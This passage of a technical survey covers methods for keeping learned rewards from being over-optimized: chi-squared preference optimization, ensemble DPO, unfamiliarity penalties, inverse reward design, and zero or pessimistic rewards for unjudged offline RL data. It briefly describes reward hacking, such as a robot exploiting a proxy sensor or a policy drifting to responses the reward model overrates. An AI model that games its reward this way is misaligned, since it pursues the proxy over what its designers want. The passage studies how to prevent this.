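Another way to be cautious is to penalize the policy instead of adjusting individual scores. RLHF's KL penalty does this, but it allows very large increases in the probability of rare responses. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which equals half the amount by which the coverage coefficient exceeds 1. The rejection-sampling repair of best-of-N uses the same penalty, but here it is applied during training.

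With scores from 0 to 1, the best policy under the chi-squared penalty can make a response at most roughly 1 + 1/β times as likely as before. When β is 0.1, this limit is a factor of 11, compared with about 22,000 under the KL penalty.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single prompt and four possible responses. If people compare ten pairs of responses drawn from the reference policy in the table below, there is a 12% chance that the rare responses X and Y never appear. The comparisons then can't show which of the two is excellent and which is worthless, and the reward model may get them the wrong way around. The table shows what happens in that case when β is 0.1. The last column uses a penalty that combines the chi-squared and KL divergences.

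| Response | True reward | Fitted reward | Reference policy | KL penalty | Combined penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| X | 1 | 0 | 5% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 5% | 94% | 26% |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 40% | 0% | 2% |

The average true reward is 0.30 for the reference policy, 0.03 with the KL penalty, and 0.36 with the combined penalty. Increasing β to 0.5 would raise the KL policy's average to 0.33, but the policy would then give Z 18% of the time, even though the comparisons show that Z is worse than W. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two methods widens as the dataset grows, even with the best β for each.

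Chi-squared preference optimization builds the combined penalty into DPO by changing one function in its loss. It replaces log z with z + log z, where z is the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. Suppose β is 0.1, the preferred response should have a reward 1 higher than the other, and the other's probability stays the same. To represent that difference, DPO has to multiply the preferred response's probability by about 22,000, but the new method has to multiply it by only about 8.8.

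This gives a guarantee under single-policy concentrability, which means the data need to cover only one good policy. The guarantee assumes that the reference policy produced the judged responses and that a single score per response explains people's preferences. The paper proves that no method can have such a guarantee, however many comparisons people make, if preferences can be circular (for example, people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A).

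In the experiment, a model with about 1 billion parameters learned to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | Chi-squared win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference at the standard setting (first row) is well within the margin of error. The new penalty helped mainly when training ran too long or β was too small.

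### When nobody knows where the data came from

A developer often can't meet the assumption about the reference policy. UltraFeedback, a widely used set of comparisons, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, and outsiders can't calculate how likely GPT-4 was to write each response. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using an ensemble of policies in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*.

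They divide the comparisons into separate subsets and train one policy on each with a cautious version of DPO. In the version they analyze, three wins in four comparisons count as three wins in six, so a few lucky wins can't imply a huge difference in reward. They then put the policies' probabilities on a common scale, give each response the lowest probability it gets from any policy, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

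Suppose one member gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Leaving out the correction, the lowest values are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which become about 71%, 14% and 14% when rescaled to sum to 1. A response that only one member favors therefore stays unlikely. To sample from this combined policy, the system draws a response from one member and accepts it with probability equal to the lowest value divided by that member's value. In this example, it accepts 70% of draws. It accepts fewer when the members disagree more, and Barla and colleagues suggest that a model could output "I do not know" after too many rejections.

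On UltraFeedback, the resulting policies beat their starting models more often than the alternatives did. The last column shows DPO with an added term that rewards imitating the data.

| Model | Ensemble | Chi-squared | DPO with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

These figures come from a faster version that combines the ensemble members' probabilities one token at a time. The data also favored the ensemble, because the other two methods lose their guarantees when the responses come from unknown models. Barla and colleagues expect a smaller difference when the responses come from the reference policy.

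Their proof covers only a finite list of prompts and responses, where judgments of one response give no information about another. The number of comparisons it requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses, so the proof can't explain the results for language models. They leave open whether any method of this type can handle both an unknown source of data and a general class of policies. Adding members leaves each one with fewer comparisons to learn from. Two or three members worked well in the experiments, and adding more made the two 7-billion-parameter models worse.

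### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) criticize the chi-squared penalty for treating all rare responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. They prefer to penalize each response by how unfamiliar it looks to the reward model.

One method trains a small second network to predict the reward model's internal features for typical responses. The second network predicts well on similar responses and badly on others, so its squared error measures how unfamiliar a response is. The system subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward model's score and picks the response with the highest result. Robotics and game-playing researchers had previously used the same kind of error as a bonus to make systems explore.

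Yu and colleagues tested this on best-of-N with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the second network only on answers to GSM8K problems, then also tried it on MATH-500 (harder math problems) and BigBench-Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The table shows accuracy at N = 512.

| Method of selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
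| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% as N increased. With the penalty, accuracy was 81.1% at N = 512, so the penalty prevented nearly all of the decline.

The last row shows that ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer did almost as well on GSM8K and better on the other two. The penalty alone should not do so well if it only accounts for the reward model's uncertainty, so it probably also picks up something about correctness. In an example from the paper, the reward model gave a high score to a long, wrong answer that left out the required final line, while the penalty favored a correct answer in the usual format. On BigBench-Hard, using the reward model's scores evidently made the results worse, and subtracting a penalty from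 them undid only part of the harm.

Familiarity also depends on the second network's training data. The network was trained on the base model's typical responses, which stood in for the ones people had judged. A low error therefore means that a response is typical, even if nobody has judged anything like it, and an unusually good answer can get a large penalty. Larger second networks predicted the features more accurately but led to slightly worse selections, apparently because they also predicted the features of unfamiliar responses well. When the target was a random network instead of the reward model, accuracy at N = 512 never rose above 74.9%. The features therefore have to be relevant to the task, and nobody can be sure in advance that the reward model learned the relevant ones.

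### Treating a stated reward as evidence

The methods so far are ways to decide how far to trust a given score. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts instead with how the score was made. A designer who writes a reward function has certain situations in mind and checks that the reward leads to good behavior there. The reward is therefore evidence about what the designer wants in those situations, but it is little evidence about what the designer wants in situations they never considered. The paper covers rewards that people write by hand or fit to examples, but the same reasoning applies to a reward model and the examples humans judged.

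In the main example, a robot crosses a map of dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer wants it to arrive quickly and stay off the grass, and writes a reward that achieves this. The designer's map has no lava, so the reward doesn't penalize it. When the robot later encounters lava in use, it may drive straight through if it takes the reward literally.

The reward is linear. Each path ξ has a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of squares of each terrain it crosses, and the reward is w·φ(ξ). Let w̃ be the weights the designer stated and w the true weights. Let φ̃ be the average features of the paths the robot takes in the designer's environment when it optimizes w̃. The method assumes that designers are more likely to state a reward if it leads to better behavior there, by the true standard:

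$$P(\tilde w\mid w)\propto e^{\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi}.$$

Here β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\propto\frac{e^{\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w),\qquad Z(w)=\sum_{v}e^{\beta\,w\cdot\phi_v}.$$

P(w) is the prior probability of w. The sum covers every reward v the designer could have stated, and φ_v is the average feature vector of the robot's paths under v. Dividing by Z(w) compares the stated reward with the alternatives. Without this division, weights that raise the value of every path would wrongly look more probable.

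No path in the designer's environment crosses lava, so the lava entry is zero in φ̃ and in every φ_v. The weight on lava therefore drops out of both the numerator and Z(w), and its posterior is the same as its prior. The robot has learned that the designer dislikes grass but nothing about lava, even though the stated reward gives lava a weight of zero.

Suppose the weight on lava could be −5, 0 or 5 with equal probability. A shortcut over one lava square is worth 3 plus that weight, and a detour is worth 2. A robot that takes its reward function literally chooses the shortcut. A robot that maximizes expected reward does too, because the average weight is zero. Uncertainty about the weight doesn't change the robot's behavior unless the robot also plans cautiously. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it choose the path with the best worst case over a sample of possible weights. The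 shortcut's worst case is −2, so the robot takes the detour.

The same calculation can prevent a kind of reward hacking. In a second version, two sensors identify the terrain and always agree in the designer's environment, much as accuracy and length go together in the judged answers. Where the robot is used, some squares look like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A reward based on one sensor fits the design as well as a reward based on the other, so the cautious robot goes to a target that both sensors recognize.

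In simulations where lava covered 5% of the map, robots that used this inference entered it less often than robots that took the reward literally. This held even when the robots had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements per square, and the designer had fitted a reward to examples of the other terrains. Both kinds of robot did worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that labeled each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as target. The inference became harder because the labels are not a linear function of the measurements, so it had to estimate both a linear reward that matched the intended behavior and the uncertainty about that reward.

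Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Adding the same amount to the features of two options never changes which scores higher under a given reward, but it can change which has the better worst case. The best reference point the researchers tried was the average behavior in the designer's environment. With that choice, a robot that is unsure what to do tries to act as it did where the designer tested it, which is close to a judged-only default.

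The robot also avoids good surprises. If the lava square were a pot of gold worth 5, the same robot would take the detour and lose 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that it will be better to use the uncertainty to ask the designer questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) presents a version that does this by asking the designer to choose between a few reward functions at a time. In its example, an assistant has learned from a designer's stated reward that she dislikes layovers, but not how she feels about overnight flights. It offers two rewards, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, which shows that avoiding the overnight flight is worth at least $2 to her. With simulated designers, a handful of such questions led to better choices in new environments than inference from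 one stated reward.

The robot can consider only the rewards the developer included. If the possible weights on lava were −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the shortcut's worst case would be 2.5, and the cautious robot would drive into the lava. The set of possible rewards can also omit the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. Probably no weighted sum of the three colors matches what the designer wants, so every reward the robot considered would be wrong, and its worst case might not include the real danger.

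## Leaving unjudged data without a learned reward

A developer can give every unjudged case the lowest possible reward instead of fitting a reward model and lowering its uncertain scores. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) contains the most direct comparison between this rule and a learned reward.

Yu and colleagues studied robots that learn from recorded data. A developer who wants a robot to cut onions may have a few recordings of it trying, with a reward for each step, and many recordings of it picking up onions or cutting carrots, without rewards. The recordings without rewards still show how the robot's movements change its surroundings, which helps an offline algorithm plan several steps ahead. But the algorithm needs a reward for every step. Yu and colleagues filled in the missing rewards either with the lowest reward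 the task allows, which they set to zero, or with the predictions of a model trained on the judged steps. In their tests, the rewards for the judged steps came from the simulator instead of from people.

The constant has to be the lowest reward. If rewards ran from −1 to 1 and every unjudged step got a 0, training would favor an unjudged step over one that people had rated −0.5.

### How the filled-in rewards change the choice

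When an action appears in both the judged and the unjudged data, the algorithm in effect averages the action's rewards, counting each unjudged appearance as zero. If a fraction f of the appearances are judged and the action's true reward is r, the average is f × r.

| Action | True reward | Judged steps | Unjudged steps | Average reward in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the handle | 0.8 | 10 | 30 | 0.2 |
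| Push the door | 0.4 | 10 | 0 | 0.4 |

The robot learns to push, although pulling is worth twice as much. If the data also included 30 unjudged steps of pushing, the average reward for pushing would be 0.1, and the robot would correctly choose to pull. When f is the same for every action, the filled-in zeros shrink all rewards by the same factor and don't change which policy is best.

Yu and colleagues prove a bound that compares the learned policy π with ρ, the mix of policies that produced the whole dataset:

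$$J(\pi)\ge J(\rho)-\text{reward bias}-\text{sampling error}+\text{policy improvement}.$$

J is a policy's expected total reward. The reward bias is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(d_\rho(s,a)-d_\pi(s,a)\big)\,(1-f(s,a))\,r(s,a),$$

where d is the share of time that a policy spends taking action a in situation s. The discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight, so 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter.

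The door example has one step, so γ is 0. Pulling makes up 80% of the data and pushing 20%, so J(ρ) is 0.72. For a policy that always pushes, the reward bias is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.48. Pushing adds nothing to this bias because all its steps are judged. The policy improvement is the new policy's value minus ρ's under the filled-in rewards, or 0.40 − 0.24 = 0.16. The theorem uses a guaranteed minimum for this term. The total is 0.72 − 0.48 + 0.16 = 0.40, the true value of pushing. With 30 unjudged steps for each action, the robot pulls instead and the reward bias is −0.15, so the wrong rewards do no harm.

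The sampling error comes from having too few recordings to know what each action leads to. It grows roughly as √((C − 1)/n)/(1 − γ)², where C is the coverage coefficient of the new policy and n is the number of recorded steps from a situation. Adding unjudged data reduces this error by increasing n. If 100 steps matter, the sampling error is multiplied by about 10,000 and the reward bias by only 100. Unjudged data can therefore be worth including in long tasks, even with wrong rewards.

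### Why errors in one direction are harder to exploit

The same formula gives the reward bias of a learned reward if we replace (1 − f)r with the true reward minus the prediction. Suppose an action makes up 1% of the data and has a true reward of 0.1, but the predictor gives it 0.9. If a policy always takes this action, the action adds (0.01 − 1) × (0.1 − 0.9), or about 0.79, to the policy's reward bias. Optimization tends to find actions whose rewards the predictor overestimates like this.

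Giving unjudged data the lowest reward can't overrate any action, so when the policy takes an action more often than it appears in the data, the bias shrinks or stays the same. Harm comes from good actions that the policy gives up, such as pulling the handle. The harm from each is at most its share of the data times its reward, so giving up a rare action can't do much damage. When a policy is trained on predicted rewards, one rare, overrated action can ruin it.

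But this guarantee is relative to the policies that produced the data. If an excellent action appears once in 1,000 steps and nobody judged it, the robot won't learn to prefer it for its reward, and that loss barely affects the bound.

### Results on both sides

The table gives scores out of 100 for six tasks. "Judged data only" means the researchers discarded the unjudged recordings, and "true rewards" means they gave the algorithm the correct reward for every step.

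| Task | Judged data only | Lowest reward | Reward predictor | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 17.2 | 82.7 | 0.0 | 83.1 |
| Large maze | 0.7 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 50.2 |
| Opening a door | 14.5 | 51.9 | 0.0 | 34.3 |
| Closing a door | 4.0 | 12.3 | 99.3 | 48.3 |
| Opening a drawer | 16.0 | 61.8 | 13.3 | 55.1 |
| Closing a drawer | 99.0 | 99.6 | 50.3 | 98.8 |

In the mazes, which come from the AntMaze benchmark, a simulated four-legged robot has to walk to a goal and gets a reward only when it arrives. Zero is therefore the correct reward for most steps, which helps explain why the lowest reward did as well as the true rewards in the medium maze. The predictor learned from only 10,000 judged steps, all from an expert, and Yu and colleagues suspect this was too few for it to generalize.

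On the door-closing task, the predictor did far better than the lowest reward and even beat the true rewards. Results for those two methods varied greatly between runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the comparison with a different offline algorithm, and the predictor again did much better on this task.

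Correct zeros can't explain all the successes. In their tests with several tasks, Yu and colleagues found that about 60% of the unjudged data succeeded at the task the robot was learning, so more than half the filled-in rewards were wrong.

They also varied the quality of the data for the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using 10,000 judged steps and about a million unjudged ones. A score of 100 is roughly expert performance.

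| Judged data | Unjudged data | Judged data only | Lowest reward | Lowest reward, filtered | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
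| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

The lowest reward did worse than judged data alone in two rows, for different reasons. With expert judged data and medium unjudged data, the true rewards did no better, so the added recordings caused the drop. With medium judged data and random unjudged data, the drop came from the wrong rewards, since the true rewards raised the score to 38.9 while the lowest reward cut it to 9.9.

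The filtered version keeps an unjudged step only if a cautious estimate of its value is high compared with those of the judged steps. This prevented the damage in the medium and random case but slightly lowered the score when all the data came from an expert.

### Which conditions decide

Giving unjudged steps the lowest reward is safest when the judged steps are a random sample of all the steps, because every reward then shrinks by the same factor. Developers can arrange this by choosing at random which steps people judge. It also works when the unjudged behavior is clearly worse than the judged behavior, because a low reward is then roughly right.

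Giving unjudged data the lowest reward can work even when the unjudged behavior is much better than the judged behavior, as the last three rows of the hopper table show. The rewards are then badly wrong, but cautious offline algorithms stay close to the data, and most of the data show good behavior. The method is less dependable in this case, however. Hu and colleagues also combined random judged data with expert unjudged data for the hopper, and the lowest reward scored 4.3, compared with 95.9 in the earlier test. They had only twice as many unjudged steps as judged ones, instead of 100 times as many, and used a different algorithm, so either change could explain the difference.

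Filling in zeros for the missing rewards does harm when the unjudged data add neither good behavior nor useful coverage, and it can do harm when there are already plenty of judged data. In a door-opening task, it raised the success rate from 31.3% to 58.8% with 2,000 judged steps from an expert, but lowered it from 14.8% to 0% with 152,000 judged steps of mixed quality.

How well a learned reward works also depends on how developers train it. In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) gave a simulated robot arm a few successful demonstrations and thousands of unjudged recordings, about a quarter of which also succeeded. The simplest rule gave every step of a demonstration a reward of 1 and every other step a 0. A reward model trained to tell the two groups apart will converge on the same rewards if it memorizes the data. The researchers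 prevented this by altering the training images, holding back half the unjudged data from the reward model, and adjusting its loss to allow for successes among the unjudged recordings. On an object-sliding task, the policy trained with the learned reward scored 214, compared with 58 for one trained with the fixed rewards and 312 for one trained with the true rewards.

How well a learned reward works also depends on the offline algorithm. In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) gave the same kind of learned reward to two algorithms. One came close to its performance with true rewards, and the other learned almost nothing useful. The successful algorithm imitates recorded actions and uses the rewards only to decide which ones to imitate, so a wrong prediction can't lead it to an action outside the data. The researchers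 suggest that this explains the difference, but they did not test it separately. If they are right, extrapolating the reward is safer when the policy can't also extrapolate to unrecorded actions.

### Using a pessimistic prediction

Hu and colleagues combine the two approaches by predicting the missing rewards and then lowering them where the judged data give little support:

$$\hat r(s,a)=\max\{\phi^\top\hat\theta-\alpha\|\phi\|_{\Lambda^{-1}},\,0\}.$$

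Here φ·θ̂ is the linear reward prediction, the second term is a penalty proportional to the uncertainty norm, and Λ is built from the judged steps alone. If the penalty is at least as large as the prediction, the step gets a reward of zero, as it would under the rule that Yu and colleagues tested. A pessimistic offline algorithm then learns from all the data.

The guarantee separates what the two kinds of data contribute. If $n_J$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of judged and unjudged steps, then, leaving out logarithmic factors,

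$$\text{loss}\lesssim\frac{A}{\sqrt{n_Jc_J+n_Uc_U}}+\frac{B}{\sqrt{n_Jc_J}}.$$

The factors $c_J$ and $c_U$ increase as the data cover the best policy better, whereas the coverage coefficient decreases. A and B depend on the number of features and the length of the task. If a developer adds 99,000 unjudged steps to 1,000 judged ones, with equally good coverage, the first term shrinks to a tenth of its original value. The second term doesn't change, because unjudged data show what actions lead to but not how good those actions are. In a task with only one step, such as choosing a single answer to a prompt, there are no later situations to learn about, so unjudged answers don't improve this guarantee.

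Hu and colleagues train ten reward predictors, take the lowest prediction, and subtract a multiple k of the predictions' standard deviation. They increase k when the average predicted reward is lower on the unjudged data than on the judged data. If the predictors overrate the unjudged data on average, k will be zero, and taking the lowest prediction will be the only remaining protection.

They tested it on the hopper and on a simulated two-legged walker.

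| Robot | Judged data | Unjudged data | Lowest reward | Plain predictor | Pessimistic predictor | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Expert | Random | 53.3 | 27.9 | 42.7 | 18.1 |
| Hopper | Random | Expert | 4.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 40.1 |
| Walker | Expert | Random | 25.7 | 2.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |
| Walker | Random | Expert | 0.4 | 95.3 | 101.4 | 15.8 |

The lowest reward beat the plain predictor when the unjudged data were poor but lost badly when they were good. The pessimistic predictor lost to the lowest reward in the first row but did well in both cases, so it is the better choice if a developer doesn't know how good the unjudged data are.

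The guarantee assumes a linear reward and linear dynamics. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lai, Chang and Wu, 2024) extends it to kernel models, which predict a case's reward from its similarity to judged cases and can represent many more reward functions. But the paper's result on how fast the error shrinks assumes that the data cover every policy the learner might consider.

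### Choosing which steps to judge

Two recent papers study which steps people should judge when they can judge only a few. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) gives every unjudged step a reward of zero, so a judgment changes only the reward of the step judged. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) uses the pessimistic predictor instead, so each judgment also changes the predicted rewards of similar steps.

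They prove a bound with one term for the fixed recordings and another for uncertainty about the reward in the situations that the best policy visits. Only the second term depends on which steps people judge. Since the best policy isn't known in advance, the method picks steps whose reward is uncertain and that can lead to situations with high estimated value. It then retrains the reward model and the policy and picks again. The table shows the share of recorded situations that needed a judgment for the policy to reach 95% of its performance with every step judged.

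| Task | Random choice | Most uncertain | Leads to high value | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 2.25% | 1.96% | 1.46% | 0.20% |
| Large maze | 2.88% | 2.79% | 2.51% | 0.15% |
| Running robot | 7.06% | 2.49% | 4.10% | 0.71% |

In the mazes, judging the most uncertain steps was hardly better than judging random ones, since many uncertain steps are in places a good policy never goes. A learned reward can evidently extend from a very small judged set to a large dataset if the judgments are well chosen. But the judgments here were exact rewards from a simulator, and human ratings would be noisier. Even 0.15% of the large maze's four million steps is about 6,000 judgments.

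### An agent with no useful reward

In all four of Hu and colleagues' mixed tests, policies trained on true rewards did worse than policies trained on pessimistic predictions. Scores on these benchmarks must therefore depend on something besides the accuracy of the rewards.

The clearest way to isolate that other influence is to remove all information from the rewards. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) uses the lowest-reward rule as a baseline for a car that has to brake for hidden pedestrians. Every recorded step got a reward of zero, whether it was dangerous or not, so anything the car learned with those rewards would have to come from the choice of recordings.

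Li, Misra and colleagues explain how this can happen. Their hoppers stayed upright even when trained on zero, random or negated rewards. The table shows the average number of steps before the robot fell, out of a maximum of 1,000, for two offline algorithms trained on the same medium-quality data. The robots in the data lasted 457 steps on average, and a policy trained to imitate them lasted 541.

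| Rewards in training | ATAC | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| True | 808 | 851 |
| Zero | 1,000 | 595 |
| Random | 999 | 447 |
| Negated | 998 | 962 |

The true reward includes a bonus for every step the robot stays upright, so the negated reward penalizes staying upright. ATAC, a provably pessimistic algorithm, still kept the robot upright almost to the end.

These results also relied on some human judgment. Before training on wrong rewards, the researchers removed the steps in which robots fell. On a dataset of random movements, ATAC lasted 79 steps with true rewards and 714 with zeros. With true rewards and the falls removed, it lasted 567, so removing the falls seems to account for most of the difference. The researchers also chose how strong the pessimism should be for each dataset based on the policies' performance under the true reward.

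### Why the agent stays within its data

Li and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a grid world in which an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a key and −1 for touching lava. A recording ends as soon as the agent touches lava, and otherwise runs to a time limit. An agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. The researchers trained an agent on these recordings with pessimistic value iteration, which assigns the lowest value to unknown futures. It learned to reach the key even when the true rewards were replaced with zeros, randomized or negated, whereas an agent that copied the recorded actions failed.

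A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the agent plans 20 steps ahead and counts each step past the end of a recording as −1.

| Recorded path | Steps with no data | True rewards | Zero rewards | Negated rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touches lava after 3 steps | 17 | −18 | −17 | −16 |
| Wanders until the limit at 10 steps | 10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Reaches the key and stays | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

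The path to the key has the highest value in every column because it never runs out of data. The penalty for unknown steps is so large that the sign of the reward hardly matters. Copying fails because an action can be common in the recordings and still lead to a path that soon ends.

More generally, Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic offline algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem, even though nobody gave it a constraint:

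$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{c}(\pi)\le 0.$$

V is a policy's expected total, r̃ is the reward in the dataset, whether or not it is correct, and c is 1 if the data never contain the chosen action in that situation and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore maximizes the reward it was given, but only among policies that stay within the data for the whole task. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct.

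The proof uses the fact that a pessimistic algorithm does nearly as well as possible under many rewards that match r̃ on the data but differ elsewhere. One of these rewards subtracts a very large amount for each step outside the data, so a policy can do well under it only by almost never leaving the data.

### Positive data bias

Staying within the data is useful only if doing so leads to good behavior. Li and colleagues call a dataset 1/ε-positively biased for a set of rewards if every policy that solves the constrained problem, for any reward in the set, has a true value within ε of the best policy's. (The full definition also allows for approximate solutions.)

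Suppose only two policies stay within the data, with true values of 0.9 and 0.8, and 0.9 is the best possible value. The agent then loses at most 0.1 whatever reward it learns from, so the bias is at least 10. If a developer adds recordings that let a policy worth 0.2 stay within the data too, a wrong reward could lead the agent to choose that policy and lose 0.7, so the guaranteed bias falls to about 1.4.

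A dataset from an optimal policy has an infinite positive bias, because the agent has to act optimally to stay within the data. Data from much worse policies can also be positively biased if longer recordings tend to show better behavior, as in the grid world. Under single-policy concentrability, a pessimistic algorithm can therefore find a nearly optimal policy if either the rewards are correct or the data have a strong enough positive bias.

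Training on wrong rewards failed in some experiments where this theory predicts it would. In a task with a running robot, every recording lasts 1,000 steps, so a recording's length doesn't indicate its quality. Policies trained on wrong rewards in this task mostly did no better than the policies that produced the data. On the hopper and walker datasets with the most varied behavior, policies also did worse with wrong rewards than with true ones.

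### The choice of data now expresses the values

When the rewards carry no information, human values can enter only through decisions about which behavior to record, when to stop recording, and what to remove. These decisions can look routine. In Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, recordings normally last 500 steps whether the robot succeeds or fails, and Li and colleagues say that such data generally have no positive bias. They changed the environment so that a recording ended when the robot succeeded, with a special marker that the algorithm treats as a state that lasts forever. With that change, two of the algorithms usually matched or beat imitation even when the rewards were wrong.

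The opposite choice can mislead an agent that has the correct reward. In the simplified grid world, suppose recordings stop when the agent reaches the key after three steps, with no marker for success. The path to the key is then worth 1 − 17, or −16, and wandering is worth −10, so the agent wanders. Customer-service logs could have the same problem if chats end soon after the customer gets a good answer but continue when they are unsuccessful.

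Li and colleagues warn that an agent can also reproduce gender, racial and other social biases in its data, and that giving the data different rewards may not easily correct this. The same property can also help, because it lets a system learn to avoid harm without examples of harm. A medical system, for instance, wouldn't need records of deliberately mistreated patients. On a safety benchmark, the researchers removed every unsafe step from the data and trained ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. These performed comparably to algorithms designed for safety, except on tasks that involved moving in a circle.

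None of this guides a system in a situation that its data don't cover, so goal misgeneralization is still possible there.

Li and colleagues suggest estimating how much of a policy's performance comes from the data. A developer trains the same algorithm with zero, random and negated rewards, then measures each policy's true performance. The estimated bias is the best attainable score divided by the gap between that score and the worst of the three. If the best attainable score is 100 and the worst of the three is 80, the estimate is 100/20, or 5. A policy trained on a learned reward that also scores about 80 has gained little from the human judgments behind that reward.

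## Transductive learning: deciding only the cases at hand

In the robot experiments, unjudged recordings were useful because they showed what actions lead to. Unjudged examples can also show which cases a system will have to decide. Vladimir Vapnik, who introduced transductive learning to computer science in the 1990s, advised people not to solve a more general problem as a step toward solving the one they have. For example, a system that has to label 1,000 particular answers doesn't need a rule for every possible answer.

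Most learning is inductive, meaning the learner finds a general rule from labeled cases and applies it to whatever comes later. A transductive learner gets the labeled cases together with a batch of unlabeled ones and only has to label that batch. It can label the same case differently in different batches, which a fixed rule can't do.

If the batch comes from the same source as the labeled cases, it adds little, because the learner could get similar unlabeled cases by ignoring some of its labels. The batch is valuable when it comes from a different source, such as a newly trained policy. The methods below first learn a general rule, then use the batch to decide where to trust that rule and where to abstain.

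### Learning with permission to abstain

In *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues proved the first general guarantees for new cases from any source. In their setting, P is the distribution of the judged cases and Q is the distribution of the new ones. Labels are yes or no, such as "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The same rule f gives the correct label for every case, judged or new, and the learner knows a class of rules that contains f.

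The learner gets n labeled cases from P and n unlabeled cases from Q. It returns a classifier h and a set S of cases that it is willing to label, and it abstains outside S. It PQ-learns the class if, for every P, Q and f, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\Pr_{x\sim P}[x\notin S]+\Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\ne f(x)\text{ and }x\in S]\le\varepsilon.$$

The full definition also requires that the running time and the number of cases needed stay reasonable (polynomial) as ε and δ shrink.

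The first term is the share of ordinary cases (fresh cases from P) on which the learner abstains. The second is the share of all new cases, including those the learner declines to label, that it labels wrongly. So if ε is 1% and the learner labels only 2% of the new cases, half of its labels could be wrong. Either term alone is easy to keep at zero, the first by always labeling and the second by always abstaining.

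The definition does not require P to cover Q. As coverage gets worse, the learner can abstain on more of the new cases, whereas the guarantees for offline reinforcement learning get weaker.

### An interval of acceptable lengths

Suppose an answer is acceptable if its length falls within an interval unknown to the learner. People judged answers of 120, 200 and 300 words acceptable, and answers of 90 and 400 words unacceptable. Only lengths between 90 and 120 words and between 300 and 400 words are still in doubt. If the learner abstains on those lengths, it makes no errors on any new answer.

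The problem is harder if people rejected everything they saw. Say they judged answers of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 1,000 words, and found all of them unacceptable. The acceptable interval could be in any of the gaps between those lengths. If the learner abstained wherever the label was in doubt, it would abstain on almost every new answer. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, point out that this natural rule can reject every new case even when P and Q are the same. (OOD stands for "out of distribution".)

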